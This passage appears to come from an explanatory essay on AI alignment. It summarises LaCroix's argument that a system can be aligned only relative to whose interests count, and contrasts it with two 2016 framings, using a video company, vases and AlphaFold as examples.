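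The video company example shows why the two conditions are not enough. The program has the objective the company wants, and we can suppose the company knows everything relevant about how it works. Neither condition holds unless the viewers are among the people the program is supposed to serve. LaCroix therefore adds a third dimension, whose interests count, and concludes that a system can be aligned only relative to somebody. Both framings of 2016 had more or less settled whose interests count in advance, since one judged a system against its designer's intent and the other against a single human's reward function.

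The two framings describe the same problem when the designer, the user and everyone else affected want the same thing, as they do with the owner's favourite vase and most of the mishaps in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". With the visitor's vase, the park and the teenagers who can't stop watching, they want different things, so the framing a researcher starts from matters a great deal.

LaCroix goes further and argues that nobody can align a machine with humanity's values in any useful detail, because the preferences that everyone shares shrink to almost nothing as more people are included. This is a strong objection to looking for shared values, but a weaker one to Russell's proposal to make trade-offs between values that people don't share.

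LaCroix also expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general, are used in more settings and affect more people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, was comparatively easy to align because its task was exact and few people had a direct stake in how it worked.
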